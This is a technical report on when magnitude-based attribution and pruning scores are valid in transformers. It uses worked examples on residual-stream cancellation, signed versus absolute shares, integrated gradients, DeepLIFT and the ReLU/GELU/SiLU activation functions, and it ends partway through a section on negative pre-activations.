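# How activation functions and architecture determine whether magnitude-based attribution is valid

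## How transformers add up contributions, and how importance is scored

Magnitude-based attribution ranks the parts of a neural network by size, measured as the absolute value of a weight, the activation of a neuron, or the length of a layer's output vector. Engineers use these rankings to choose what to delete from a model so that it needs less compute. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use them to choose which parts to examine. Both groups assume that a part that adds more matters more. This assumption holds only in some architectures, because a network sums the contributions of its parts, and terms in a sum can cancel.

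This report mostly concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks (FFNs), process each position separately.

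### The residual stream

No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each layer computes an output and adds it to a running total, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. This way of looking at transformers comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate. If $x^0$ is the embedding, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block $l$, then the final state at a position, in the form that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives it, is

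$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_l a^l + \sum_l m^l.$$

A contribution is what one component adds to a sum inside the network, and a write is a contribution to the residual stream. A write stays in the total unless a later write offsets it.

Each attention layer is itself a sum over several heads. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$. These attention weights come out of a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add to 1. The head multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

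$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

$A$ determines where the head takes information from, and $W_O W_V$ determines what it does with that information. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and adding the outputs, which makes it possible to speak of a single head's contribution.

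Before each layer, the model normalizes a copy of the stream, leaving the stream itself at its original scale. RMSNorm, the common version, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the standard arrangement in the Llama family of models, which has one RMSNorm before each attention layer, one before each MLP layer, and a final one before the output.

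At the end, the model takes the dot product of the normalized final state with a vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its raw score, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. Since a dot product distributes over a sum, the logit splits into one term per contribution $c$:

$$z_t = \sum_c \frac{c \cdot (\gamma \odot w_t)}{\rho}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the final gain, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\rho$ is the divisor that the normalization computed. The equation is exact for that value of $\rho$, although $\rho$ depends on all the contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) extends this decomposition to individual neurons and individual channels of attention heads, each of which contributes a fixed vector multiplied by a single number.

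### MLP layers as sums over neurons

In a plain MLP layer, neuron $k$ has two weight vectors. The layer takes the dot product of its (normalized) input $x$ with the read vector $r_k$, passes the result through an activation function $\phi$, and uses the resulting number to scale the output vector $d_k$:

$$m(x) = \sum_k \phi(r_k \cdot x)\, d_k.$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls each term a sub-update. A sub-update's effect on a token is the product of a static part, $w_t \cdot d_k$, which depends only on the weights, and a dynamic part, the activation, which changes with the input. If this product is positive, the neuron raises the token's probability relative to tokens for which the product is smaller.

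Most models use one of three activation functions. ReLU returns $\max(0, z)$. GELU returns $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. SiLU, also called Swish, returns $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid.

Most current models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input:

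$$m(x) = \sum_k \phi(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)\, d_k.$$

The first factor, $\phi(g_k \cdot x)$, is the gate value, and the second, $u_k \cdot x$, is the up value. Their product is the neuron's activation. The layer is called SwiGLU when $\phi$ is SiLU and GEGLU when $\phi$ is GELU. A gated neuron has three weight vectors where a plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count constant. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use GEGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another, which is why the gated form matters for scoring.

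Many large models also split the MLP layer into smaller MLPs called "experts". In a mixture-of-experts model such as the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a router selects a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. The combined output is still a sum over neurons, but each term is also multiplied by the router's weight for that expert.

### Models with more than one running sum

Some transformers replace the single residual stream with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier language models increasingly adopt them. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to them with a second set of weights. A matrix may also mix the streams between layers. Without this mixing, the output of layer $k$ reaches a later layer $j$ multiplied by a single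 number, the dot product of $j$'s read weights with $k$'s write weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* does use mixing, but it constrains the read, write and mixing weights to be non-negative, and for the read and write weights it gives avoiding signal cancellation as the reason. The weights can shrink or enlarge a layer's output before a later layer reads it, but they cannot reverse it. Two layers can still produce opposed outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a different design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer reads its own softmax-weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes separately for every token. In both designs, the size of a contribution depends on which later layer reads it, so a score that uses only the norm of the output when it is written leaves out that dependence.

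### Size, signed effect and causal effect

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" to mean identifying which components are responsible for a model's prediction. Three different quantities can be used to measure responsibility, and it is easy to compute one and describe it as another.

The size of a contribution is its norm, $\|c\|$, which is not specific to any output. The signed effect, called direct logit attribution, is the contribution's term in the logit sum above. It is positive if the component raises the chosen token's logit and negative if it lowers it. The causal effect is the change in the model's behaviour when researchers remove, or ablate, the component and let the rest of the network recompute. They usually do this by replacing the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

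A small example shows how they differ. The stream has two coordinates and no normalization, and the logit of the chosen token equals the first coordinate. Components A, B and C write (0, 5), (2, 0) and (−3, 0). A later neuron, D, applies a ReLU to the second coordinate and adds 0.6 times the result to the first, so it writes (3, 0). The logit is 0 + 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

| Component | Write | Size | Signed effect | Change in logit after setting the write to zero |
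|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| C | (−3, 0) | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| D | (3, 0) | 3 | +3 | −3 |

C and D are the same size but have opposite effects on the logit. A is the largest component and has no direct effect, yet removing it lowers the logit by 3 because D contributes nothing without A's output. The last column counts this 3 twice, once for A and once for D, so causal effects need not add up to the logit the way signed effects do.

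Even signed effects can be scored in two ways. Here their absolute values sum to 8 and their net is 2. Oskin distinguishes scores that divide a component's effect by the absolute total from scores that divide it by the net. The two agree only when no component has a negative effect on the token.

Direct logit attribution misses what happened to A. Jantsch and colleagues note that the method generally leaves out effects that pass through later layers, so it is least informative for early components, whose influence is mostly indirect. Ablation measures both direct and indirect effects but needs a separate run of the network for every component. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, so testing its neurons one at a time on a single prompt takes 36,864 runs. Scores that can be computed from one run, or from the weights alone, are appealing in large part because they avoid this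 computation.

### The common magnitude scores

A magnitude score keeps the size of a weight, activation or contribution and discards its sign or direction. These are the usual ones:

- **Weight size:** the absolute value of a weight, or the norm of a row or column of a weight matrix. Its classic use is pruning, which deletes the smallest weights.
- **Activation size:** a neuron's activation, averaged or maximized over a set of texts. Researchers use it to find neurons specific to a style, a language or a topic.
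- **Activation frequency:** how often a neuron or feature is active on texts of some kind, often in combination with activation size.
- **Output norm:** the length of the vector that a head, neuron or layer writes. It serves to pick out influential heads and neurons, and to find layers that can go.
- **Attention weight:** $A_{ij}$ itself, as a measure of which tokens a head drew on, or of which heads specialize in, say, images or refusals.
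- **Gradient norm:** how sensitive a chosen output is to small changes in a token's embedding, an activation or a parameter, regardless of direction.

People who look for redundant layers often measure the distance between the stream before and after a block, $\|x^{l+1} - x^l\|$. In a plain residual stream, the difference is exactly the block's output, so this distance is the same score as the output norm.

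Unlike the other scores in the list, the gradient norm measures sensitivity and does not depend on how much a component wrote. In the example above, the gradient of the logit with respect to the stream just before D is (1, 0.6). A, B and C all write into that same sum, so they all have the same gradient norm, about 1.17. The gradient norm cannot rank the outputs of heads within one layer for the same reason. Taking the dot product of the gradient with what each component wrote instead gives 3 for A, 2 for B and −3 for C. Removing a component lowers the logit by exactly this amount here (so removing C raises it by 3), because D's ReLU stays in the same linear region. In a real network, this gradient–input product is a first-order approximation to the effect of ablation. The score is signed unless its absolute value is taken.

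These practices are still common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists "magnitude analysis" first among six families of methods for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour. Its premise is that elements with larger numerical values "often exert greater influence on the model's computation". Zhang and colleagues call it a lightweight heuristic, suited to a first pass before more rigorous tests, and warn that a later layer might cancel a large feature. *Mechanist* (2026), a system that automates interpretability research, includes magnitude analysis in its library of methods and ranks by parameter norms, activation statistics and distances between layers. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) goes further and presents the norm of the hidden state as a way to explain predictions that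 takes little compute, in place of trained classifiers or gradients.

Scoring a neuron by the size of its activation made sense in ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs exactly zero, so it contributes the zero vector and deleting it changes nothing on that input. When the neuron is active, its activation is positive and scales its output vector without reversing it. The activation's size therefore fully specifies it, although the output vectors of different neurons can still oppose one another. GELU can return negative numbers, so size alone no longer specifies the activation. Geva and colleagues give these negative values as the reason they need the absolute value when they score a neuron by $|\phi(r_k \cdot x)| \cdot \|d_k\|$.

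Neurons may also be the wrong units to rank. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. The residual stream is likely to be crowded in this way because many neurons write to it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so unrelated writes can interfere.

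## When the size of a contribution measures its importance

Suppose that contributions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ add up to $y$. They might be the neurons of one MLP layer, the weighted inputs of one neuron, or every write to the residual stream at one position. How much their sizes reveal about their importance depends on the cancellation ratio, which divides the size of the sum by the sum of the sizes:

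$$\kappa = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|}.$$

The numerator is the net size and the denominator is the gross size. By the triangle inequality the net cannot exceed the gross, so $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Squaring the net size shows where the cancellation comes from:

$$\|y\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \|v_i\|\,\|v_j\| \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

The first sum depends only on the sizes. The second depends on the angles $\theta_{ij}$ between contributions, and a magnitude score leaves those out.

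Take $n$ contributions that all have size $a$, so that the gross size is $na$.

- **Aligned.** If they all point the same way, every cosine is 1, the net size is also $na$, and $\kappa = 1$.
- **Random.** If the directions are random and independent, each cosine averages zero and the cross terms roughly vanish. That leaves $\|y\|^2 \approx na^2$, so the net size is about $a\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa \approx 1/\sqrt{n}$.
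- **Opposed.** If every contribution has a partner of equal size pointing the opposite way, the net is zero and so is $\kappa$.

The random case matters most in practice because it doesn't require any component to systematically oppose another. If the outputs of $n$ neurons are equal in size and unrelated, the ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.018 for an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small. A ratio well above this benchmark suggests that the contributions partly agree or that a few of them dominate, and a ratio well below it suggests systematic opposition. When the sizes $a_i$ are unequal, the benchmark rises to $\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,/\sum a_i$.

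### Shares of a single output

For a single number, such as one logit, the condition is exact. Let $P$ be the total of the positive contributions and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. The gross is $P + N$ and the net is $|P - N|$, and these are equal only if $P$ or $N$ is zero. So a contribution's share of the total size equals its share of the output only when all the contributions have one sign. (For vectors, they must all point in the same direction.)

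Otherwise the share by size is $\kappa$ times the absolute value of the true share. Within one sum, size still ranks the contributions correctly by how far each one alone moves the output, but it loses the sign and gets the scale wrong. Between sums with different $\kappa$, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, a neuron with 10% of the total size accounts for about 11% of the absolute value of the net where $\kappa = 0.9$, and for all of it where $\kappa = 0.1$.

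If three writes to one logit are +6, −5.5 and +1, their net is 1.5 and their gross (the sum of their absolute values) is 12.5. The ratio of net to gross is 0.12.

| Write | Share of total size | Share of the net | Logit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 48% | 400% | −4.5 |
| −5.5 | 44% | −367% | 7.0 |
| +1 | 8% | 67% | 0.5 |

Deleting the smallest write removes 8% of the total size but reduces the logit by two thirds. Deleting the two largest instead leaves a logit of 1.0, which is closer to the original.

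### What small size guarantees

Size does support one kind of conclusion. If an engineer removes a set $S$ of components, the triangle inequality limits the damage to the sum:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in S} v_i\Big\| \le \sum_{i \in S} \|v_i\|.$$

Removing components whose sizes add up to a small total therefore causes little local error, whatever their directions. This is the argument for dropping the long tail of small neurons in a layer. Their total size must be small, because a thousand writes of size 0.01 can still add up to 10. Even then, later layers may amplify the small local error.

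The bound is on absolute error. Relative to the net, the error can be as large as the removed share of the total size divided by $\kappa$. In the example above, this is 8% divided by 0.12, or 67%, which is the error that removing the +1 causes. To guarantee a relative error below 5% at the same $\kappa$, an engineer would have to remove less than 0.6% of the total size.

A large component is not guaranteed to have a large effect. Removing it alone changes the sum by exactly its size, but the change may be in a direction that affects neither the output nor any later layer. If the engineer also removes an opposing component, the two changes can offset each other. A large size is therefore a reason to test a component, but the test may show that it has little effect.

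In pruning theory, *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2018) quantifies the effect of cancellation in fully connected ReLU networks. It uses the reciprocal of the cancellation ratio, $\Delta = 1/\kappa$, for the weighted inputs of each neuron. Its algorithm keeps a random sample of each neuron's incoming weights, favouring those that supply a large share of the neuron's input on at least one example. It samples positive and negative weights separately. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the contributions within each group all have the same sign, so their sizes give their exact shares of the group's sum.

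Subtracting one group from the other can increase the relative error. If the algorithm estimates $P$ and $N$ to within a relative error $\varepsilon$, the error in their difference can reach $\varepsilon(P + N)$, which is $\varepsilon\Delta$ relative to the net. If $\Delta$ doubles, $\varepsilon$ must be halved to keep the net equally accurate, which takes about four times as many samples. Baykal and colleagues' upper bound on the number of weights to keep in a layer therefore grows with the square of the product of $\Delta$ over that layer and every later one. Because it is only an upper bound, a low ratio doesn't show that compression must fail. In their experiments, the method cut networks trained on images of digits and clothing to about 15% of their original size without significant loss of accuracy, and networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to about 50%.

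### Signed shares, and what they hide

A signed share measures how much of the total a contribution supplies along the total's own direction:

$$s_i = \frac{\langle v_i, y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1 because the dot product distributes over the sum and $\langle y, y\rangle = \|y\|^2$. A share is negative when the contribution points against the total, and it can exceed 1 when other contributions offset it. When $y$ is a single number, the share reduces to $v_i / y$, the third column of the table above.

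Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) introduced this measure for transformers in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They split each embedding in BERT, an early language model, into four terms: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the accumulated biases. The input's share was dominant at first but fell to 4.5% by the last layer. The feed-forward share was 40% or more in most layers, while the attention share never averaged above 30%. The biases, which few analyses count, supplied up to 23% of the output embedding.

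Signed shares can also mislead, because they don't show how much the components cancel. Suppose one component writes (1, 10) and another writes (1, −10). The total is (2, 0), and each has a signed share of exactly one half. But the cancellation ratio is 0.10, because nearly all of what each component wrote is missing from the total. Changing or pruning just one of them produces a large value in the second coordinate, which is passed to later layers. Grouping components hides cancellation in the same way, since a term such as "all attention outputs" is already a net figure.

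In trained language models, the gross contribution is much larger than the net. Oskin scored individual neurons and attention channels by their signed contributions to the predicted token's logit. The contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net across 18 models, and 20 times the net on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Those figures correspond to cancellation ratios of about 0.07 and 0.02. On the model with the GPT-2 small architecture, the same attribution gave three different counts of the components needed to reach 90% of a prediction: 53 when Oskin divided by the net, 11,974 when dividing by the positive contributions alone, and 23,971 when dividing by the total of absolute values.

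The count of 53 also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from adding up contributions from the most positive downwards and stopping at 90% of the net, before subtracting any negative ones. By that rule, the +6 in the three-write example explains the whole logit by itself, although alone it would give 6 rather than 1.5. Part of the drop from 23,971 to 53 therefore comes from the counting rule. Ablation gives better evidence that a small number of components can be enough. Oskin searched for sets of components that could still produce the token with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero, and the median set had eight members.

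Oskin also compared rankings by specificity, which is the drop in the chosen logit after removing the top components, divided by the average change in all the other logits. With 64 components removed, the signed ranking scored 5.5, the ranking by absolute contribution 3.2, and the ranking by activation size 2.7. The absolute ranking does poorly partly because it selects large negative contributors, whose removal can raise the logit.

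A score should come with its gross size, its net size and the ratio between them, so that readers can tell whether a small total is made of small parts or of large parts that cancel out.

### Averaging over inputs

Cancellation can also happen across inputs, when an analyst averages a signed effect over many prompts. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which concerns simulated consumer choices, has a compact example. Two edits to a prompt, each absent (0) or present (1), produce the output

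$$f(y_1, y_2) = -1 + 2y_1 + 2y_2 - 4y_1y_2.$$

Adding either edit raises the output by 2 if the other is absent and lowers it by 2 if the other is present. The average effect is zero, and so is its absolute value, but the average of the absolute effects is 2.

For this reason *AtP* (2024), which estimates the effects of ablations from gradients, averages the magnitudes of effects over prompts rather than taking the magnitude of the average. It reports that effects often have opposite signs on different prompts, and that this, combined with imprecise estimates, could cause important components to be missed. (Cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects is a separate problem for gradient estimates.) Its "cancellation ratio" is $1 - \text{net}/\text{gross}$, so unlike $\kappa$ it increases with cancellation, reaching 1 when cancellation is complete.

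Averaging magnitudes prevents random noise in the estimates from canceling out and gives every component a positive score. Reporting the mean effect alongside the mean absolute effect addresses this. If a component has a large mean absolute effect but a mean effect near zero, either its estimates are noisy or it raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others. Looking at individual inputs can tell these apart.

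The same problem affects methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, examined TracIn, which scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the test example's gradient. In a small news classifier, only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were bias terms. The total magnitude of the gradients on these biases over the training data exceeded that on all the other weights, yet the biases moved only about a sixth as far during training because most of their updates cancelled out. Leaving the biases out of the score helped it identify training examples that mattered more. Retraining without the examples ranked most helpful then lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.036 when the biases were included.

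### Attribution methods that preserve the sum

Researchers studying how to attribute a prediction to its inputs addressed cancellation before most work on transformers did. Their central requirement is completeness, which means that for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, the attributions must add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. The attributions must keep their signs for this to hold. For example, attributions of +6, −5.5 and +1 add up to a change of 1.5, but their absolute values add up to 12.5.

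For a linear model without a bias term, gradient times input satisfies completeness relative to an all-zero baseline, because each input's gradient is its weight. Completeness can fail when the model is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input receives zero attribution even though it fully determines the output.

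Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. Completeness holds in general by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Computing the average typically takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input.

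Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from further axioms that integrated gradients gives the natural division. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. The sum also depends on the baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists an unstated baseline among the hidden choices behind many failures of attribution.

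The function $y = \min(i_1, i_2)$, which a network can compute as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, shows most clearly how much attributions can differ while still satisfying completeness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to motivate part of their method, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network in place of gradients. At a ReLU, DeepLIFT's basic "Rescale" rule multiplies every incoming contribution by the same factor, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input.

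Take $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero. The ReLU receives +3 from $i_1$ and −1 from $i_2$, and outputs 2. The factor is 1, so Rescale credits +3 of the ReLU's output to $i_1$ and −1 to $i_2$. Subtracting these from the direct path's contributions leaves $3 - 3 = 0$ for $i_1$ and $0 + 1 = 1$ for $i_2$. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to the smaller input, although the output would be zero if the larger input were zero.

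DeepLIFT's "RevealCancel" rule measures the effect of the positive part twice, once without the negative part and once with it, and averages the results. Adding +3 alone raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it when −1 is already present raises the output from 0 to 2, so the average effect is 2.5. The negative part has no effect when added first and lowers the output by 1 when added second, so its average effect is −0.5. The credit is then $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ for $i_1$ and $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for $i_2$.

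| Method | Credit to $i_1 = 3$ | Credit to $i_2 = 1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between the two divisions somewhat subjective. The better choice depends on the purpose. Only the smaller input matters when the inputs change slightly, but both matter when one is removed, so someone deciding what to delete should prefer the even split.

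Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on simulated DNA, with a network that had to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. They kept Rescale in the convolutional layers because RevealCancel can credit inputs that never push a neuron past its threshold and may be noise. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because finite differences do not obey the chain rule.

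### Why positive-only scores lose track of later layers

Several other methods treat the two signs separately to stop them from cancelling. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) groups RevealCancel with Deep Taylor Decomposition and with a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) called LRP-αβ. Some of these go further and discard the negative contributions altogether. Under their "$z^+$ rule", each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

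$$Z^+_{ji} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik} h_k)},$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of input $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into neuron $i$. Within one layer this is reasonable, since each neuron's relevance splits into positive shares that add up to 1. The trouble comes from repeating it.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that a long product of non-negative matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank one. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with non-negative mixtures of the same columns, which always lie within the cone. The cone narrows with each layer until all the columns point in nearly the same direction. The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns.

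A network with two neurons per layer can show the collapse. Suppose that at each layer the first neuron passes back relevance (0.6, 0.4) and the second passes back (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, starting from the first output gives (0.50016, 0.49984) and starting from the second gives (0.49984, 0.50016). The two explanations are almost identical, although they concern different outputs. If the second neuron passes back (−0.4, 0.6) instead, the two results stay perpendicular through any number of layers. Negative entries can therefore prevent the collapse, though they don't always.

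A rank-one matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$, a multiple of $c$. The later layers determine $v$, so they can change only the scale or sign of the result. Researchers normally rescale these scores before displaying them as a heat map, which removes the scale. The heat map therefore hardly depends on the later layers, even though they determine the network's decision.

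Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 images with two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the affected methods, the heat map for the correct class was nearly identical to the map for a randomly chosen class. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results. It was at least 0.99 for most of the methods with modified backward rules. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and basic LRP, which in ReLU networks is equivalent to gradient times input.

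DeepLIFT also separates the signs but avoids the failure, so the separation doesn't cause it. DeepLIFT keeps both parts, and at each linear layer a negative weight turns positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues disabled this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the same insensitivity differently, arguing that these heat maps represent the input information a network used rather than scoring the inputs. Under either explanation, the maps are a poor guide to how much each input raised one class's score relative to another's.

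The same risk applies to a magnitude score computed by multiplying the absolute values of successive weight matrices, since these are also non-negative. If the matrices meet the theorem's other conditions, then over enough layers the score will rank early components in much the same order whichever output it starts from. Keeping the signs through every layer and taking the absolute value only at the end avoids forcing the rankings to converge.

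## Checking the activation function: ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Whether a neuron's activation can be negative depends first on the activation function, which is also the quickest thing to check in an unfamiliar model. The function's input is the pre-activation $z$, which equals $r_k \cdot x$ in a plain MLP layer. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all return $z$ or a value close to it when $z$ is large and positive, but they differ when $z$ is negative.

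| Function | Formula | Range | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 and up | 0, for every $z \le 0$ |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z) = \frac{z}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})\right)$ | about −0.17 and up | −0.170, at $z \approx -0.75$ |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$ | about −0.28 and up | −0.278, at $z \approx -1.28$ |

Setting the derivative to zero locates the negative minima of GELU and SiLU. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the GELU derivative as $\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z)$. For SiLU, the condition simplifies to $z\,\sigma(z) = z + 1$, so the lowest output is exactly 1 more than the input that produces it.

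### What ReLU guarantees

A ReLU activation is never negative, so the sign of a neuron's direct effect on a token's logit depends only on the weights. For any given token, an analyst can therefore sort the neurons into those that can only directly raise its logit and those that can only directly lower it, before running the model on any text.

The guarantee does not cover the sum, because some output weights are positive and others are negative. Suppose neuron A has an output weight of +1 for some token and neuron B has −1.2. Their pre-activations are 4 and 3 on the first prompt, and B's is −1 on a second prompt.

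| Neuron and prompt | Pre-activation | Output weight | Contribution with ReLU | With GELU | With SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first prompt | 4 | +1 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +3.93 |
| B, first prompt | 3 | −1.2 | −3.60 | −3.60 | −3.43 |
| B, second prompt | −1 | −1.2 | 0 | +0.19 | +0.32 |

On the first prompt, the two ReLU neurons together add only 0.4 to the logit, out of a gross contribution of 7.6, a cancellation ratio of 0.05. Both would rank high by size, and removing either one alone would move the logit by about 4, but removing both would lower it by only 0.4. Switching to ReLU therefore doesn't make a magnitude score valid.

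Activation sizes are also hard to compare between ReLU neurons. Lederer (2021) points out in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* that multiplying a ReLU's input by any non-negative number multiplies its output by the same number. Making a neuron's read vector ten times longer and its output vector ten times shorter therefore makes its activation ten times as large without changing the function the network computes.

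### What changes with GELU and SiLU

With GELU and SiLU, the weights alone no longer determine the sign of a neuron's effect. In the last row of the table, neuron B lowers the token's logit when its pre-activation is positive and raises it slightly when its pre-activation is negative.

GELU's negative values follow from its derivation. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) starts with a neuron that randomly keeps its input $z$, with probability $\Phi(z)$, or replaces it with zero. GELU is the average result. An input of −1 is kept about 16% of the time, so the output is −0.16. An input of −3 is almost never kept, so the output is −0.004.

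GELU and SiLU therefore both dip below zero and then rise back toward it as the input becomes more negative, so a more negative input can give an output closer to zero. SiLU rises more slowly, and is still −0.14 at −3 and −0.03 at −5. Taking absolute values adds another ambiguity, because a SiLU activation of magnitude 0.27 could come from a pre-activation of −1 or about +0.44, and the two would push the output in opposite directions.

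*Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) introduced Swish, the family of functions $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$. Swish equals SiLU when $\beta = 1$ and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its lowest value is $-0.278/\beta$. The paper found that a large percentage of pre-activations in a trained network lay between −5 and 0, where the dip is.

In a plain layer the dip limits how much a single neuron can subtract: at most 0.17 times the length of its output vector with GELU, or 0.28 times with SiLU. It would be reasonable to guess that amounts this small are a side effect of choosing a smooth function that trains well, and that an analyst can ignore them. (In a gated layer, the up value removes this limit.)

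### Clamping the negative side

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested that guess in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They argue that many interpretability methods still treat a neuron as active only when its pre-activation is positive, an assumption that was correct for ReLU but that researchers applied to other activation functions without checking.

They focused on "Wasserstein neurons", a small group that earlier work on pruning had found to be unusually sensitive. To find them, they ran the models on Wikipedia text, collected each neuron's pre-activations, and rescaled these to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because of the rescaling, the distance depends on the shape of the distribution and not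 on the size of the pre-activations, so a neuron can score highest on this measure without standing out on a magnitude score.

Neurons with a large distance tend to map similar inputs to very different outputs. Kong and colleagues also measured this property directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons by distance overlapped heavily with the top 1% by the direct measure in every layer, and selecting neurons by the direct measure instead gave qualitatively the same results.

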